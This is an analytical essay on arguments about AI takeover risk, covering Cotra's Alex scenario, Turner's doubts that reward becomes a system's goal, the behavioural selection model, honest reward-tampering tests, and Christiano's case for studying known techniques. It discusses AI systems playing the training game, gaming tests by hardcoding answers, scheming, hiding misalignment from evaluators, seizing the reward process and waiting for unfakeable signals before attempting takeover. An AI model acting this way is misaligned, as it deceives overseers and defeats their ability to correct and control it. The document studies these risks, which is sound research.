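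Turner's example is a robot that learns to put trash in a can while a person presses a reward button. When the robot succeeds, its network is probably processing the trash and the can, so the update strengthens the computations that recognise and grab trash. If the robot later learns that the button causes the updates, it has no obvious reason to pursue the button, since training never strengthened any computations about it. Likewise, we wouldn't expect a robot trained in a blue room to start pursuing blue walls.

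Turner disputes the argument that training produces systems that aim for reward because it selects for systems that get a lot of it. He thinks the same reasoning would wrongly imply that evolution produced creatures whose main aim is to spread their genes. If reward always coincides with, for example, trash being put in the can, selecting for one also selects for the other. Some theorems show that certain learning algorithms end up maximising reward, but he points out that they assume a system that explores all its options, and a real system that tried every action would soon destroy itself.

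Much of Cotra's derivation holds despite this. She claims that Alex will act in training as if it were maximising reward, but leaves open whether it values reward for its own sake, and her second route to takeover assumes it does not. The disagreement is about whether training will produce a strategy of working out what scores best. Cotra says it would be "dangerous and brittle" to bet that deep learning can produce a system like Alex yet will favour honesty even when honesty predictably earns less reward.

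One reply to the example of the blue wall is that Alex trains on many tasks, and reward is among the few things they have in common. Training may therefore strengthen a habit of asking what will score well, which helps with every task, more often than a habit of grabbing trash, which helps with one. The post *Physics of RL* builds a toy mathematical version of this argument. A comment on the post credits it with formalising the intuition, provided that what a system learns in one environment transfers to others. Turner partly conceded the point in 2022, when he wrote that a broad curriculum might reinforce thinking about reward, but that it would reinforce the rewarded activities just as much.

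Turner took back more in a later essay on his website, turntrout. He had argued that a system would acquire its main goals early in training, before it knew what reward was. That may be true of a robot that starts from nothing, but a language model has already read about reward by the time reinforcement learning begins, so training could strengthen thoughts about reward from the start. Turner now considers reward-seeking more likely than he did in 2022, but he still predicts that ordinary training will not produce it spontaneously. He says he would be wrong if somebody showed that a system trained in the standard way interferes with its reward signal and prefers getting reward without completing the task to completing the task without reward more than 70% of the time, across varied tasks.

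He also separates reward-seeking from specification gaming, where a system scores well in an unintended way, such as by writing the expected test answers directly into a program. He accepts that current systems do this often. In the comments on the essay's forum version, *2025 era reward hacking does not show that reward is the optimization target*, one commenter describes systems such as OpenAI's o3 as wanting to "solve the task" in a sense closer to reward than to human intention. Another asks why the distinction matters, since a system in use may have no reward signal to seize. A third replies that it matters a good deal for strategy, because developers who expected a pure reward-seeker would concentrate on protecting the reward process. The same commenter adds that future systems may well keep learning from reward while in use.

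Mallen and Shlegeris, in *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* (2025), explain why training alone may not settle the matter. They ask which motives would cause a system to behave in ways that training rewards, and find three kinds that do about equally well:

- **Fitness-seekers** want reward itself, or something close to it, such as developers choosing to deploy them.
- **Schemers** want something that lies beyond training, such as power in the long run, and score well in order to get it.
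- **Kludges** are collections of narrower motives, perhaps one for each kind of reward, that together happen to produce high-scoring behaviour.

All three could look the same in training but might act very differently afterwards. Some kludges would lead a system to take over if it could, while others would lead it to go on behaving much as it did in training. So even if Alex plays the training game perfectly, we need a further argument about which kind of motive it has before we can conclude that it would take over. Training might favour a single goal that applies everywhere, as Cotra's picture suggests, because such a goal is simpler. It might instead favour a kludge, because a habit takes less computation than a plan.

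Mallen and Shlegeris also doubt that training will be thorough enough to remove every motive that scores slightly below the maximum. Current systems still behave in many ways as pre-training left them, and many probably never discover the exploits that training would have rewarded. This seems to be the best reply to Cotra's remark about a brittle bet, because developers need not rely on deep learning being conveniently weak if they stop training well before the system has found every way to score higher.

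A later comment, *clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model*, calls the model quite predictive in the short to medium term but says that it leaves out how a system might change its motives by reflecting on them. In Parker's terms, the model may be adequate for asking what a training scheme encourages, but not what a very capable system would conclude after thinking about its own aims for a long time.

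### Alex and the training of 2026

Developers in 2026 still train models in roughly the way Alex is trained, first on prediction and then with reinforcement learning on many kinds of task. Several details have changed, and some of those changes affect the derivation.

Cotra named the method after human feedback because she expected people's judgements to be especially important. Automatic checks, such as tests that a program must pass, now provide much of the feedback. The incentive behind the training game remains, because a faulty test can make reward diverge from what the developer wants, just as a gullible evaluator can. (Cotra noted that many researchers already considered fully automatic rewards riskier.) But a system trained mostly against tests learns to exploit tests, and may get less practice at the psychological manipulation common in Cotra's examples.

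Cotra's division between a laboratory phase and a deployment phase looks less realistic. Companies release one system after another and use each to help build the next, which is closer to her main forecast than to her Alex scenario. This gives developers more chances to notice trouble, as well as capable systems that could help supervise a stronger one. Cotra considered this kind of supervision the most important possible exception to her claim that the argument transfers, but she doubted that anyone could easily turn it into a workable plan.

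Developers also test systems before release and change the training when they dislike the results. Mallen and Shlegeris point out that this puts an AI system interested only in immediate reward at a disadvantage, because developers may notice and reject it. That could favour either the motives developers intended or motives that are better hidden. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* (2026) describes the difficult choice this creates for a company in a race, which can deploy a visibly misaligned system, train against the warning signs and risk hiding them, or fall behind.

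Cotra pictured Alex going from an image of a screen to a keystroke, but today's systems write out their reasoning, and a researcher might hope to learn from it whether they are playing the training game. Turner cautions that a line such as "to get higher reward, I should do X" is ambiguous. The system might be using "reward" loosely to mean doing well, repeating what it has read about AI, pursuing reward for the sake of another goal, or valuing reward itself.

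The assumption of naive safety effort fits worst, at least as a description of stated policy, since Google DeepMind's 2025 safety plan explicitly addresses misaligned AI. Such plans may not go far enough. Cotra made the assumption to show what would happen without them, so it does not have to be true, but her "more likely than not" is not a forecast for companies that do more.

### The extrapolator's circle

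All these comparisons are between Alex and the AI of 2026, which is itself only a proxy. Comparing Alex with the target system is harder, because judging whether a proxy is suitable seems to require detailed knowledge of the target, and anyone with that knowledge would not need the proxy. The philosopher of science Daniel Steel calls this problem the extrapolator's circle in *Across the Boundaries*, a 2008 book about extrapolation in biology and social science. Trott's *Escaping the extrapolator's circle* reviews the book with research on language models in mind.

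Steel's main example is aflatoxin, a poison produced by mould. It causes liver cancer in rats but apparently not in mice, and researchers wanted to know which animal was the better guide to humans. They could not ethically feed it to people. Steel argues that they only needed to compare the stages where the species were likely to differ in ways that mattered, so they did not have to know the whole process in humans.

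Trott recounts that the rat was a better model for humans than the mouse. The first phase of metabolism was similar in all three species, but in the second phase mice detoxified the poison very effectively, while rats and humans did not. Human cells in a dish also showed the same kind of genetic damage as rat cells.

Steel adds a shortcut. Khosrowi (2019), in *Extrapolation of causal effects*, illustrates it with a chain of causes:

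C → X → A → Z → B → E → Y

C is exposure to the poison and Y is cancer. If C can affect Y only through E, researchers can check whether changes in C affect E in humans. If they do, any differences at earlier stages were not large enough to block the effect, so researchers don't have to examine those stages one by one.

The same can be tried on Alex, whose chain runs roughly like this:

imperfect rewards → understanding of the training → behaviour that serves the score over the intention → the same motives under weaker control → an attempt to take control

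Alex and the target system seem unlikely to differ much at some stages. Any system that can do AI research will understand how people train AI, and developers choose the rewards and can describe them. The two are more likely to differ later, in the motives they have after training and in whether those motives still guide them when control weakens. Under Steel's method, these later stages are the ones to compare.

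The stages closest to the outcome are the hardest to observe. The closest is whether the system would take control if it had a real chance. Cotra notes that nobody can safely create that chance as a test, and that a capable system might recognise a fake one. It could wait for a sign that would be too hard to fake, such as someone factoring an extremely large number (an example she credits to Christiano).

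Researchers can test an earlier stage. Redwood Research describes "honest tests", in which developers actually give a system control of its own training inside an isolated container and watch whether it sets its reward to the maximum. A system that cares only about immediate reward should take the offer if it believes the offer is real. A schemer, or a system that mainly wants to be deployed, would have reason to refuse. Taking the offer is therefore informative, but refusing it does not show that the later stages are safe. Steel's shortcut needs a stage that is observable and impossible to bypass, and Alex's chain does not seem to have one.

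Khosrowi identifies a more general problem, which arises when neither the cause nor the effect has yet occurred in the target. He calls this predictive extrapolation. The aflatoxin case involved attributive extrapolation, because people had already eaten the poison and some had developed cancer, and the question was whether the poison had caused the cancer. Khosrowi's example of predictive extrapolation is a programme that gives out free bed nets against malaria. The nets may work in one region because people hang them over their beds, and fail in another because people use them for fishing. If nobody has ever distributed nets in the second region, researchers cannot learn from its statistics whether the programme will work there.

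Reasoning about powerful AI relies even more on prediction, because the second region already exists and powerful AI does not. For such cases, Khosrowi suggests using other kinds of evidence, such as asking people what they would do with a net. They may be wrong or have reasons to mislead, but they know something about their own habits. Similarly, AI developers can say how they intend to train their next systems, and their answers are some evidence because they make the decision. Asking works much less well for predicting how those systems will behave. One could ask an AI system what it would do with more power, but on Cotra's account a system that plays the training game would give whatever answer scores best.

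Cotra put little trust in experiments on the systems of 2022. In the *Appendices* she imagines aliens who learn that a human spaceship will land in ten years and who have some mice to study. They could learn little from the mice about whether humans would conquer them, and might do better to reason from general principles. She thought small AI systems were more informative than that, but took the analogy more seriously than most researchers did. Her model therefore borrows the training procedure of existing AI but not its behaviour. This partly avoids the circularity, because people can know a training procedure in advance. She then has to derive everything between that procedure and the future system's behaviour.

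She described evidence that would change her view. Researchers would take a system that can recognise red objects, reward it for approaching them, and correctly predict that it will learn to approach purple ones instead because that behaviour is a more natural result of training. If they could do this repeatedly in different domains, she would be more willing to believe that they also know when training will fail to produce a system that plays the training game. She expected even optimists to find such results hard to produce.

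### When different models agree

Another way to gain confidence in a model that nobody can check against its target is to build several others and see whether they give the same result. Richard Levins, a population biologist, recommended this in 1966, writing that "our truth is the intersection of independent lies". The philosopher William Wimsatt later developed the idea under the name "robustness". Each model contains false simplifications, but if models with different simplifications all lead to the same conclusion, it probably does not depend on any particular one.

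Suppose we change Volterra's model of fish populations by limiting how many prey the sea can feed. Fishing still raises the number of prey and lowers the number of predators, but the two populations now settle towards a balance instead of cycling endlessly. The original equations were therefore a reliable guide to the effect of fishing but not to the cycles.

Cotra makes such a claim when she says that a more realistic story would not change her high-level conclusions unless it changed one of her three assumptions. She partly tests this by varying Alex's motives and the safety measures. Redwood Research has since varied the length of an episode, which makes a large difference. Suppose a system cares only about reward in the current episode, and the episode ends when it finishes one short task. It has no time to overpower anyone before the reward arrives, so a takeover gains it nothing unless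 it can cooperate with copies in other episodes. If it treats its whole period of use as one episode, takeover becomes much more plausible. Carlsmith, in *Scheming AIs*, likewise expects such systems to try to seize the reward process only if that leads to more reward within the episode. The conclusion about takeover therefore depends on episode length, which the three assumptions leave out.

The conclusion that a capable system will resist correction and acquire resources gets some support from a very different model, Omohundro's argument about idealised agents, which doesn't assume any training method. This agreement would be stronger evidence if the two models were independent. However, both assume that the system pursues some goal consistently over a long period, and a system made up of narrow habits patched together might not. Wimsatt warned that models can agree because they share an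 assumption that nobody has varied. Cotra names Christiano as the person who most influenced her views on alignment, and the post on behavioral selection thanks Cotra for her comments, so these authors did not develop their models separately either.

Training on an imperfect score favours behaviour that exploits the imperfections. This weaker conclusion follows from several accounts that disagree about what a trained system wants. Cotra derives it from Alex's understanding of its evaluators. Mallen and Shlegeris derive it from selection among motives, without assuming that the system has any long-term goal. Turner doubts that reward will be the system's main aim, but the conclusion also fits his account, in which reward strengthens whatever led to it, and a shortcut can lead to reward as easily as honest work. A safety researcher can therefore plan for exploited rewards without first settling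 what the system wants, whereas planning for a takeover attempt requires a view on its motives and how long-term they are.

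## The argument that existing techniques are no worse a guide than the alternatives

Cotra had to give Alex some training method, and she chose one that developers already used. She could have invented a new method, or reasoned about an idealised agent and left training out altogether. Paul Christiano had made the main argument for her kind of choice several years earlier. He never set it out in steps, but it comes to roughly this:

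1. Nobody knows which techniques powerful AI will use.
2. Every other picture of it that is definite enough to work with also makes specific assumptions.
3. Those assumptions are at least as doubtful as the assumption that known techniques will lead to powerful AI.
4. Known techniques have a real chance of being enough.
5. If they are not enough, the eventual system will probably still use many of them, or raise many of the same problems.
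6. Researchers can test a concrete model made from known techniques.

So researchers should start from known techniques.

The first three premises show only that existing techniques are about as good a guide as the alternatives, and Christiano seems to have seen it that way. In *A possible stance for AI control research* he weighed the risk of studying the wrong techniques against the risk that more abstract work makes wrong assumptions, and judged the two "on comparable terms". He favored existing techniques mainly because people know a lot about them and can experiment on them. His other reasons included that safety work matters more if powerful AI comes soon.

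Shah and colleagues add a practical reason that does not depend on how existing techniques compare with the alternatives. If powerful AI might well arrive through current methods, a developer needs safety measures it could put in place at any time, and those measures have to fit the systems it is building.

### How likely known techniques were to be enough

In November 2016, Christiano put the chance of prosaic AGI at more than 10% and knew of no convincing argument against it. He also thought the previous thirty years had shown that learning algorithms with plenty of computing power and data can do surprisingly well compared with approaches that require researchers to understand how to think.

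Christiano supported the figure by imagining someone in 1990 who was forced to write down a concrete way that AGI might work. He thought this person could easily have put 10–20% on the group of possibilities that Christiano called prosaic AGI in 2016. If asked only what prosaic AGI would look like, the same person could have put 20–40% on the right answer. If so, concrete guesses about AI can stay useful for about 25 years.

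The exercise is weak evidence because Christiano made the 1990 estimate himself in 2016, when he already knew which line of research had done well. That sort of knowledge is very hard to set aside. It would be more convincing to collect what researchers wrote in 1990 and count how many of them described something like deep learning.

Both figures are now a decade old. Christiano's later estimates, from the Dwarkesh Podcast episode *Paul Christiano — Preventing an AI takeover*, concern timing. They are 15% by 2030 and 40% by 2040, and they don't separate known techniques from new ones. Shah and colleagues call the current paradigm the most plausible route to highly capable AI in the foreseeable future, which suggests a probability well above 10%. But they define the paradigm broadly, as anything that scales up computation and data, uses learning and search to turn them into abilities, and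 relies on new algorithms to do this more efficiently. A system could fit that description and look very little like a language model. Such a broad definition makes the prediction more likely to be correct, but less useful to a researcher deciding what to study.

### What it costs not to know the details

Someone could accept that known techniques might be enough and still prefer to wait until the details are clear. Christiano answers that there is a limit to how much knowing the missing details could help.

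Suppose one important detail is unknown, such as the broad design of the network, and let p be the probability of the likeliest option. A researcher can simply work on that option. In the worst case, her work is useless if any other option turns out to be right, so on average a fraction p of her effort counts. If she had known the answer in advance, all of it would have counted. Therefore:

speed-up from knowing the detail in advance ≤ 1/p

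If the most likely option has a probability of 25%, the limit is 1/0.25, or four. Four years of uninformed work are then worth, on average, at least one year of fully informed work.

The true cost is usually lower, because some of the work survives a wrong guess. If a fraction s of it does, the share that counts on average is

p + (1 − p) × s

If p is 25% and s is 50%, this is 0.25 + 0.75 × 0.5 = 0.625, so knowing the detail would speed up the work by a factor of only 1.6. Christiano thought s was high in practice. He wrote that existing alignment proposals depended only weakly on most of what people would learn by building prosaic AGI, including the network design and the exact training objectives.

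The limit is less reassuring than it seems because it applies to only one detail at a time. If three independent details each had a most likely option with a 25% probability, the researcher would be right about all three only once in 64 times, and the limit would rise from 4 to 64. Christiano responds that the details most likely to be critical are large architectural decisions, and that there are not many of those to choose from.

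The 25% figure is also an average. If only a finished solution is useful, a lone researcher who chooses an option with a 25% chance of being right has a 75% chance of producing nothing useful. A field can avoid this risk by having four groups each work on one of four equally likely options, so that a quarter of its work is useful whichever option proves right.

### Expert systems

Christiano's essay describes a rebuttal he had encountered, that someone who followed his advice in the 1970s would have worked on how to control expert systems. These programs, once a leading approach to AI, apply rules written by people, such as which disease to consider when a patient has certain symptoms. On this view, little of the work on controlling them would help today, because modern AI systems learn from data instead.

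Christiano drew the opposite lesson from the case and thought research on controlling expert systems sounded "pretty good". He suggested three points on which he and his critics might disagree.

One question is how likely it seemed at the time that old-style AI would scale far beyond human level. He asks whether people have in mind a probability of 3%, 10% or 30%. To him, 10% seemed quite pessimistic but still high enough to matter a great deal.

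He also considered how useful the research would be now. He called it "about a wash" compared with the abstract research that people could do today, since both make assumptions that don't fit current systems well.

They might also disagree about the value of starting early on abstract questions. Christiano thought that a ten-year head start would be worth little today, because researchers could catch up with some additional work. Ten years of practical work in the 1970s would have been worth far more if the problem had become urgent in the 1980s.

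Some invented values show which of these matters most. Suppose practical work on expert systems would have been worth 100 if they had led to powerful AI and 5 if they had not, while abstract work would have been worth 30 in the first case and 5 in the second. If expert systems had a 10% chance of success, practical work has an expected value of 14.5 and abstract work 7.5. The practical researcher made the better choice, even though she was probably going to fail. But if abstract work would have been worth 15 in the second case, its expected value rises to 16.5 and it becomes the better choice. The argument therefore depends a good deal on Christiano's judgement that the two kinds of work would be about equally useful today, and he offers little evidence for it.

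Most safety methods developed for expert systems would not have carried over to neural networks. A person can read an expert system's rules and trace how it reached a conclusion, and a method that relied on this would not help much with a network's weights. Some of the problems would have been the same, though, such as how to check the advice of a system that knows more than the person checking it. Christiano was more optimistic about this in 2019 than in his essay. AI Impacts' *Conversation with Paul Christiano* records his view that aligning expert systems would involve a lot of the same reasoning as aligning systems that learn. He also expected future systems to share many subproblems with present ones, but he doubted that the eventual solution would look the same. He allowed that his own approach might prove "totally useless" if developers did not build powerful AI by searching for behaviour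 that works well in practice.

Expert systems looked promising to capable people but did not lead to powerful AI. That should lower anyone's estimate that today's leading technique will, though it is hard to say by how much from a single case.

### Whether abstract theory assumes less

In 2015, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) instead looked for problems that researchers could not solve even if the challenge were far simpler. It argued that solutions to these problems would be useful however people eventually designed powerful AI.

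MIRI's main example is programming a computer the size of Jupiter to fill the universe with diamond. Given unlimited computing power, researchers know roughly how to write a program that gets a high score from a sealed box that outputs scores. The program considers every possible description of the box, keeps those that fit its observations, and takes the actions that should score well according to them. It doesn't need to interpret what the descriptions contain. No box outputs a score for diamond, so the diamond program would have to identify carbon atoms in its own model of the world, and keep identifying them after it learned that atoms are made of smaller parts. MIRI observed that nobody knew how to write such a program, even with a computer that size.

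MIRI also argues from history that humanity has a reasonably good record of laying theoretical foundations decades early, though it concedes that our record of predicting long-term technological trends is poor. In 1950 Claude Shannon explained how a computer could in principle play perfect chess, 46 years before the chess computer Deep Blue. Alan Turing and Alonzo Church developed a theory of computation that proved very useful once computers existed. If MIRI is right, theorists can avoid guessing about the target system, and Christiano's second premise is false.

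Shannon's idea lasted well. Shah and colleagues mention the program that reached superhuman strength at Go in 2016 by combining deep neural networks with a search through possible moves. In 1950, Shannon had worked out something useful for a kind of program that he could hardly have described. But MIRI's examples are all successes, and a fair test would include the general theories that nobody ended up using. Chess also has exact rules, so Shannon knew what would count as a solution, whereas nobody has an equally exact statement of what it would mean for an AI system to do what people want.

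Theory pays for its wider coverage with weaker conclusions. Omohundro's argument about idealised agents, for instance, holds however people build the agent. But a developer who wants to use it must first find out whether her network resembles such an agent, so the theorist has only put off the specific assumption. The diamond problem similarly supposes that a programmer writes the goal in terms of the system's picture of the world, which is not how developers train language models. (MIRI could fairly answer that it wanted concepts from the exercise and never meant anyone to run the program.)

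We can use the arithmetic from the previous pages to compare theory with work on known techniques. Suppose a theory helps equally with every possible design, while practical work helps only if known techniques turn out to be enough, and the chance of that is 25%. Theory is then the better choice if an hour of it is more than a quarter as useful as an hour of practical work on techniques that turn out to be enough. If practical work would keep half its value even when known techniques aren't enough, theory has to be more than 0.625 times as useful.

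In *AMA*, an online question session held in 2021, Christiano said that a mathematical research programme on the theory of learning was probably less valuable than more directly applicable work, "though not by a huge factor". He had just left the AI company OpenAI, largely because he wanted to do more conceptual and theoretical research. Researchers can reason on paper about known techniques as well as about idealised agents, so they can prefer existing techniques as a model and still do very few experiments.

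MIRI also hedged. Its 2016 talk *Using Machine Learning to Address AI Risk* presents a second research agenda, based on the possibility that future AGI will have much in common with present-day machine learning. MIRI had earlier produced alignment research papers, but by 2025 it described its more recent output as governance work and a book. Organisations change direction for many reasons, so this does not settle whether the theory would have succeeded.

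Theory is clearly useful in one kind of case, when it points to a danger that current systems are too weak to show. Theoretical models of intelligence usually imply that a capable agent learns quickly from a little experience while in use. Such a system might revise its concepts after training, and its goals might drift as a result. Shah and colleagues discussed this risk in April 2025 but did not address it directly, because language models seemed far too weak at that sort of learning. Part of their evidence was ARC-AGI, a test designed to be easy for humans and hard for AI. Later models have scored far higher on tests in that series. High scores do not mean that a system's goals will drift, but they make the reason for postponing the question much weaker than it seemed to researchers who relied only on the systems of early 2025. Shah and colleagues did recommend watching for this ability,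 and they list abstract work on agents among the longer-term bets worth funding.

### Designs that nobody has thought of

Choosing the least doubtful of the available pictures of future AI works well only if at least one of them is good. The physicist and philosopher Pierre Duhem made the general point using theories of light. Physicists had taken light to be either a swarm of projectiles or a wave in some medium, so evidence against one idea seemed to prove the other. Duhem asked why light could not be something else, and modern physics does describe it as something else.

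The philosopher Kyle Stanford turns this worry into an argument from history in *Underdetermination of Scientific Theory*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. Theories of motion went from Aristotle's to Descartes's to Newton's and then to today's. At each stage, the available evidence also supported the later theories, but nobody had conceived of them yet. Stanford thinks this pattern is typical of science, and infers that present theories probably also have good alternatives that nobody has conceived of. Buonocore, Margoni and Pero (2023) point out in *Conceiving the Inconceivable* that the argument also assumes that scientists usually proceed by ruling out rival theories, which is a poor way to find the truth if the true theory was never among the candidates.

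Stanford wrote about theories, whereas Christiano's argument compares models. In *Extending the Argument from Unconceived Alternatives*, Rowbottom applies Stanford's reasoning to models too, along with predictions and methods, among other things.

Philosophers disagree about how much Stanford has shown. Ruhmkorff accepts that the problem deserves a response but argues that Stanford has not established that science fails to conceive of all the relevant alternatives. Philip Kitcher, replying to a related worry, asked critics to produce a rival so that people could judge whether it was serious. That demand is reasonable when someone is deciding what to study, because nobody can study a design that nobody has thought of, but it is less reasonable when someone is estimating probabilities. If a researcher gives four designs a 25% probability each, she leaves none for any other design. If she reserves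 half of the probability for designs missing from her list, each of the four falls to 12.5%, and Christiano's limit on the loss from ignorance rises from four to eight.

The objection is weaker for AI than for physics, because a theory of light can be true before anyone thinks of it, but people can't build a design until someone has thought of it. An unknown design therefore needs time to be invented, and then to overtake methods that already work. Shah and colleagues argue that current methods have a large head start in expertise and investment, and that continued progress with them reduces the incentive to fund alternatives. So unconceived designs should matter less for forecasts of the next five years than for forecasts of the next thirty, unless AI systems that do research find them much sooner than people would.

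The objection that future AI may be unlike existing techniques also applies to the alternatives. People who build abstract theories can use only the concepts they have, and a very unfamiliar kind of AI might not fit those concepts either.

### Which premises carry the argument

The table applies the earlier formula, p + (1 − p) × s, to illustrative inputs. It shows how useful a theory that covers every design would have to be, relative to well-aimed work on known techniques, for the two to be equally good investments.

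| Chance that known techniques are enough (p) | No work survives a wrong guess (s = 0) | A quarter survives (s = 0.25) | Half survives (s = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.02 | 0.27 | 0.51 |
| 10% | 0.10 | 0.33 | 0.55 |
| 25% | 0.25 | 0.44 | 0.63 |
| 60% | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.80 |

If practical work on known techniques would be useless should those techniques prove insufficient for powerful AI, a sceptic who puts the chance that they are enough at 2% should prefer almost any theory that is of some use. If half of the work would still be useful, the same sceptic should switch to a theory only if it is at least about half as useful as practical work. For anyone who doubts that known techniques will be enough, the argument therefore depends mostly on the premise that future systems will reuse them or at least raise the same problems. Christiano supports this premise with the plausible judgement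 that learning will probably play a part in powerful AI, even if other techniques do too.

The possibility of testing makes practical work more useful. In the AI Impacts interview, Christiano named several things he expected people to learn from more advanced AI, including whether a system would behave well only to gain trust that it could later betray, and whether systems would exploit knowledge that their overseers lacked. People can look for both behaviors in real systems and may find that their expectations were wrong.

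Tests have limits, however, and MIRI gives an example. In 2002, Bird and Layzell used an automatic search to design a circuit that would produce an oscillating signal. One of the resulting circuits used the tracks on the board as a radio receiver and amplified a signal from a nearby computer. They would never have discovered this if they had tested their method only in a simulation of the features they considered relevant. A model built from known techniques can fail in the same way if it leaves out something that turns out to matter.

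The weakest premise is that rival assumptions are at least as doubtful. Christiano admits that the comparison requires complex judgements about the course of AI, and he gives no method for making them. But his argument only needs the assumptions to be about equally doubtful, because the ability to test ideas on existing techniques can then favor using them as a guide. Researchers can also consider more than one picture of future AI. The researcher Jacob Steinhardt, for instance, gives rough weights to several proxies.

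This argument is a reason to start with known techniques, but it doesn't make them more likely to lead to powerful AI. It still works at Christiano's original estimate of 10%, which implies odds of nine to one against. Believing that present methods will lead to powerful AI requires separate evidence, such as the record of progress that Shah and colleagues cite.

The choice of which methods to study depends partly on how much harm a wrong guess would do. If current methods stall before AI becomes dangerous, much of the safety research on them will lose its relevance, but much of the danger it was meant to prevent won't arise either, so the wrong guess will have done little harm. A wrong guess would do far more harm if a different method took over and kept improving.

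## Choosing what to work on under deep uncertainty

What to prepare for and what to expect are separate questions. A homeowner can buy fire insurance without expecting her house to burn down, because her decision depends on how bad a fire would be and what the insurance costs, as well as on how likely a fire is. Only the likelihood bears on whether she should expect one. People discussing future AI often confuse the two questions. A researcher who says she is "assuming" that known techniques will lead to powerful AI might be making a forecast or just explaining how she chose her project.

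In *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years*, written for the research organisation RAND, Lempert, Popper and Bankes (2003) make this separation for long-term policy in general. They propose that planners stop asking what the long-term future will bring and instead ask which present actions would serve our long-term interests. They doubt that anyone can answer the first question reliably, but think people can often answer the second well enough to act.

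### When people can't agree on the odds

Fire insurance is a case of ordinary risk. Nobody knows which houses will burn, but insurers have good records of how often houses do, and everyone agrees that a fire is bad. Lempert and colleagues use the term "deep uncertainty" for situations in which people do not know, or cannot agree on, at least one of the following: the right model of how the system works, the probabilities to put into the model, and how to value the possible outcomes. (They took the phrase from a talk that the economist Kenneth Arrow gave on climate policy in 2001, though the definition is their own. Frank Knight had already distinguished risk from uncertainty in 1921.)

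Powerful AI meets all three conditions. Cotra and Turner disagree about how training shapes a system's motives, which is a disagreement about the model. On the probabilities, Holden Karnofsky's Cold Takes essay *How we could stumble into AI catastrophe* notes that estimates of the risk from misaligned AI range from about 1% to 99%. People also differ in what they want to avoid. Some mainly fear a careless race, and others mainly fear that the wrong company or country will win it. Helping a leading company move faster could therefore look harmful to the first group and useful to the second.

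The standard way to decide under uncertainty is to list the possible outcomes of each option, weight them by probability and choose the option with the best average outcome. Lempert and colleagues accept this method where the probabilities have a solid basis. Otherwise, the recommendation is only as good as the guesses behind it, and each side in a dispute can choose the guesses that favour its plan. Lempert and colleagues also regard any single story about the future, or small set of stories, as "bound to be wrong". Their alternative is to have a computer generate hundreds to millions of scenarios and look for a strategy that does reasonably well in most of them.

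This problem is less serious than it sounds for anyone who reasons from one concrete model of AI, because their complaint is mainly about plans that work only if one particular story comes true, and a researcher can use a story without making such a plan. Their own method needs a program to generate scenarios. For their main example, sustainable development, they adapted an existing simulation called Wonderland. A similar program can vary the speed of AI progress, but it can't generate a design that nobody has thought of.

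### The surprise-free projection

Planners used single baselines long before anyone applied them to AI. The best-known example comes from Herman Kahn and his colleagues at the Hudson Institute, a policy research organisation. In *Toward the Year 2000*, Kahn and Wiener (1967) identified thirteen long-term trends that seemed likely to continue, such as urbanisation, the accumulation of scientific knowledge and a growing capability for mass destruction. They then projected quantities like population, literacy and national income. The result was a "surprise-free" projection, which they defined as "one that seems less surprising than any other specific possibility". From it they derived a "standard world" and several "canonical variations". Muehlhauser (2016), in *Evaluation of some technology forecasts from "The Year 2000"*, counts their book on the subject, *The Year 2000*, among the most famous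 and respected products of professional futurism.

The definition compares the projection only with other specific possibilities, so a surprise-free projection can be unlikely overall. Similarly, known techniques can be the most likely single route to powerful AI and still probably be the wrong one. In *Hudson Standard World #1*, Kahn and Martel (1974) offered their baseline as a heuristic device for bringing out disagreements and asked readers not to treat it as a prediction. They wrote that they would not be surprised if things turned out differently, but would be much less surprised if events roughly followed the outline.

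In their surprise-free forecast, Kahn and Martel expected the growth rates of world population and economic output to peak around 1975–1985 and then fall, largely because people would become richer and move to cities. Even a surprise-free forecast therefore requires judgement about which trends will continue and which will change. Deciding which features of today's language models will last requires the same sort of judgement.

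### Nearcasting

Karnofsky's nearcasting, introduced in 2022, is close to a surprise-free projection for AI strategy. He believed that AI might make this the most important century in history, but he found it hard to say what anyone should do about it, because actions that would help under one theory of how events will unfold would do harm under another. He proposed to simplify the problem by assuming that powerful AI arrives in a world much like today's. The name comes from "nowcasting", as in FiveThirtyEight's estimate of who would win an election held today. Cold Takes compares the future to a voyage and suggests asking where the ship is pointed now before asking where it will end up.

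The scenario borrows Magma, the fictional company from Cotra's model. Magma's leaders have good reason to think they could develop powerful AI within about a year, using human feedback on diverse tasks. They can hold a system back for six to 24 months to make it safer without worrying that a competitor will deploy a similar but less safe one first. Engineers may have improved on the transformer, but AI still learns by trial and error, and nobody can say much about what goes on inside a trained model. AI has many new commercial uses, though it has not yet pushed economic growth above 30% a year. The scenario thus combines the earlier no-new-principles assumption about technology with an assumption that society hasn't changed much.

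With that much settled, people can ask fairly definite questions, such as how Magma should spend its extra months. Two researchers who worked through the scenario made a proposal that would have been hard to reach in the abstract. Suppose Magma starts with a 10% chance of producing an aligned system and a rival has a 4% chance. Magma's system is probably misaligned, so a good test will usually lower Magma's estimate, and may well lower it below 4%. Magma should then prefer to let the rival try. The researchers therefore suggested that companies agree in advance to deploy whichever of their systems turns out to be best aligned.

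The same pair also estimated the chance that Magma would avoid an existential catastrophe, meaning one that destroys humanity or permanently ruins its prospects. One said 25% and the other 56%, even though they had agreed on the company, the training method and the state of the world. Fixing the scenario had therefore removed only some of the uncertainty.

Karnofsky claimed three benefits for nearcasting and called all of them speculative. First, it provides a starting point. Once people know what they would do if powerful AI arrived in today's world, they can ask how a later arrival would change the answer. Second, it directs attention to the most urgent cases. If powerful AI arrives soon, the world will probably still resemble the present one, people will have little time to react, and preparation by the few who are already paying attention will matter more. Third, people can repeat the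 exercise every few years and learn from how the conclusions change. A nearcast made in 2026, for instance, would start from a world in which agents already write most of the new code at a leading AI company.

The case for urgency seems the strongest of these. Learning from repetition is limited, because a recommendation that survives several rounds might be right or might reflect the same mistake each time. Karnofsky argued that feedback of any kind is hard to get in this field, not that repetition provides a good feedback loop.

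More generally, he also cautioned that people are arguably bad at reasoning about hypothetical futures, and that most of the best human knowledge rests on observation and experiment. He expected any nearcast to look "pretty silly" in some respects later. He still thought the work worth doing, partly because he found the evidence against long-range thinking weaker than people assume, and partly because many valuable ideas have come from people who worked on a neglected question without a proven method. Such work depends heavily on telling robust themes from details. His example was climate, where one can reasonably predict that the world will warm over several decades but not whether it will rain on a given day a few weeks from now.

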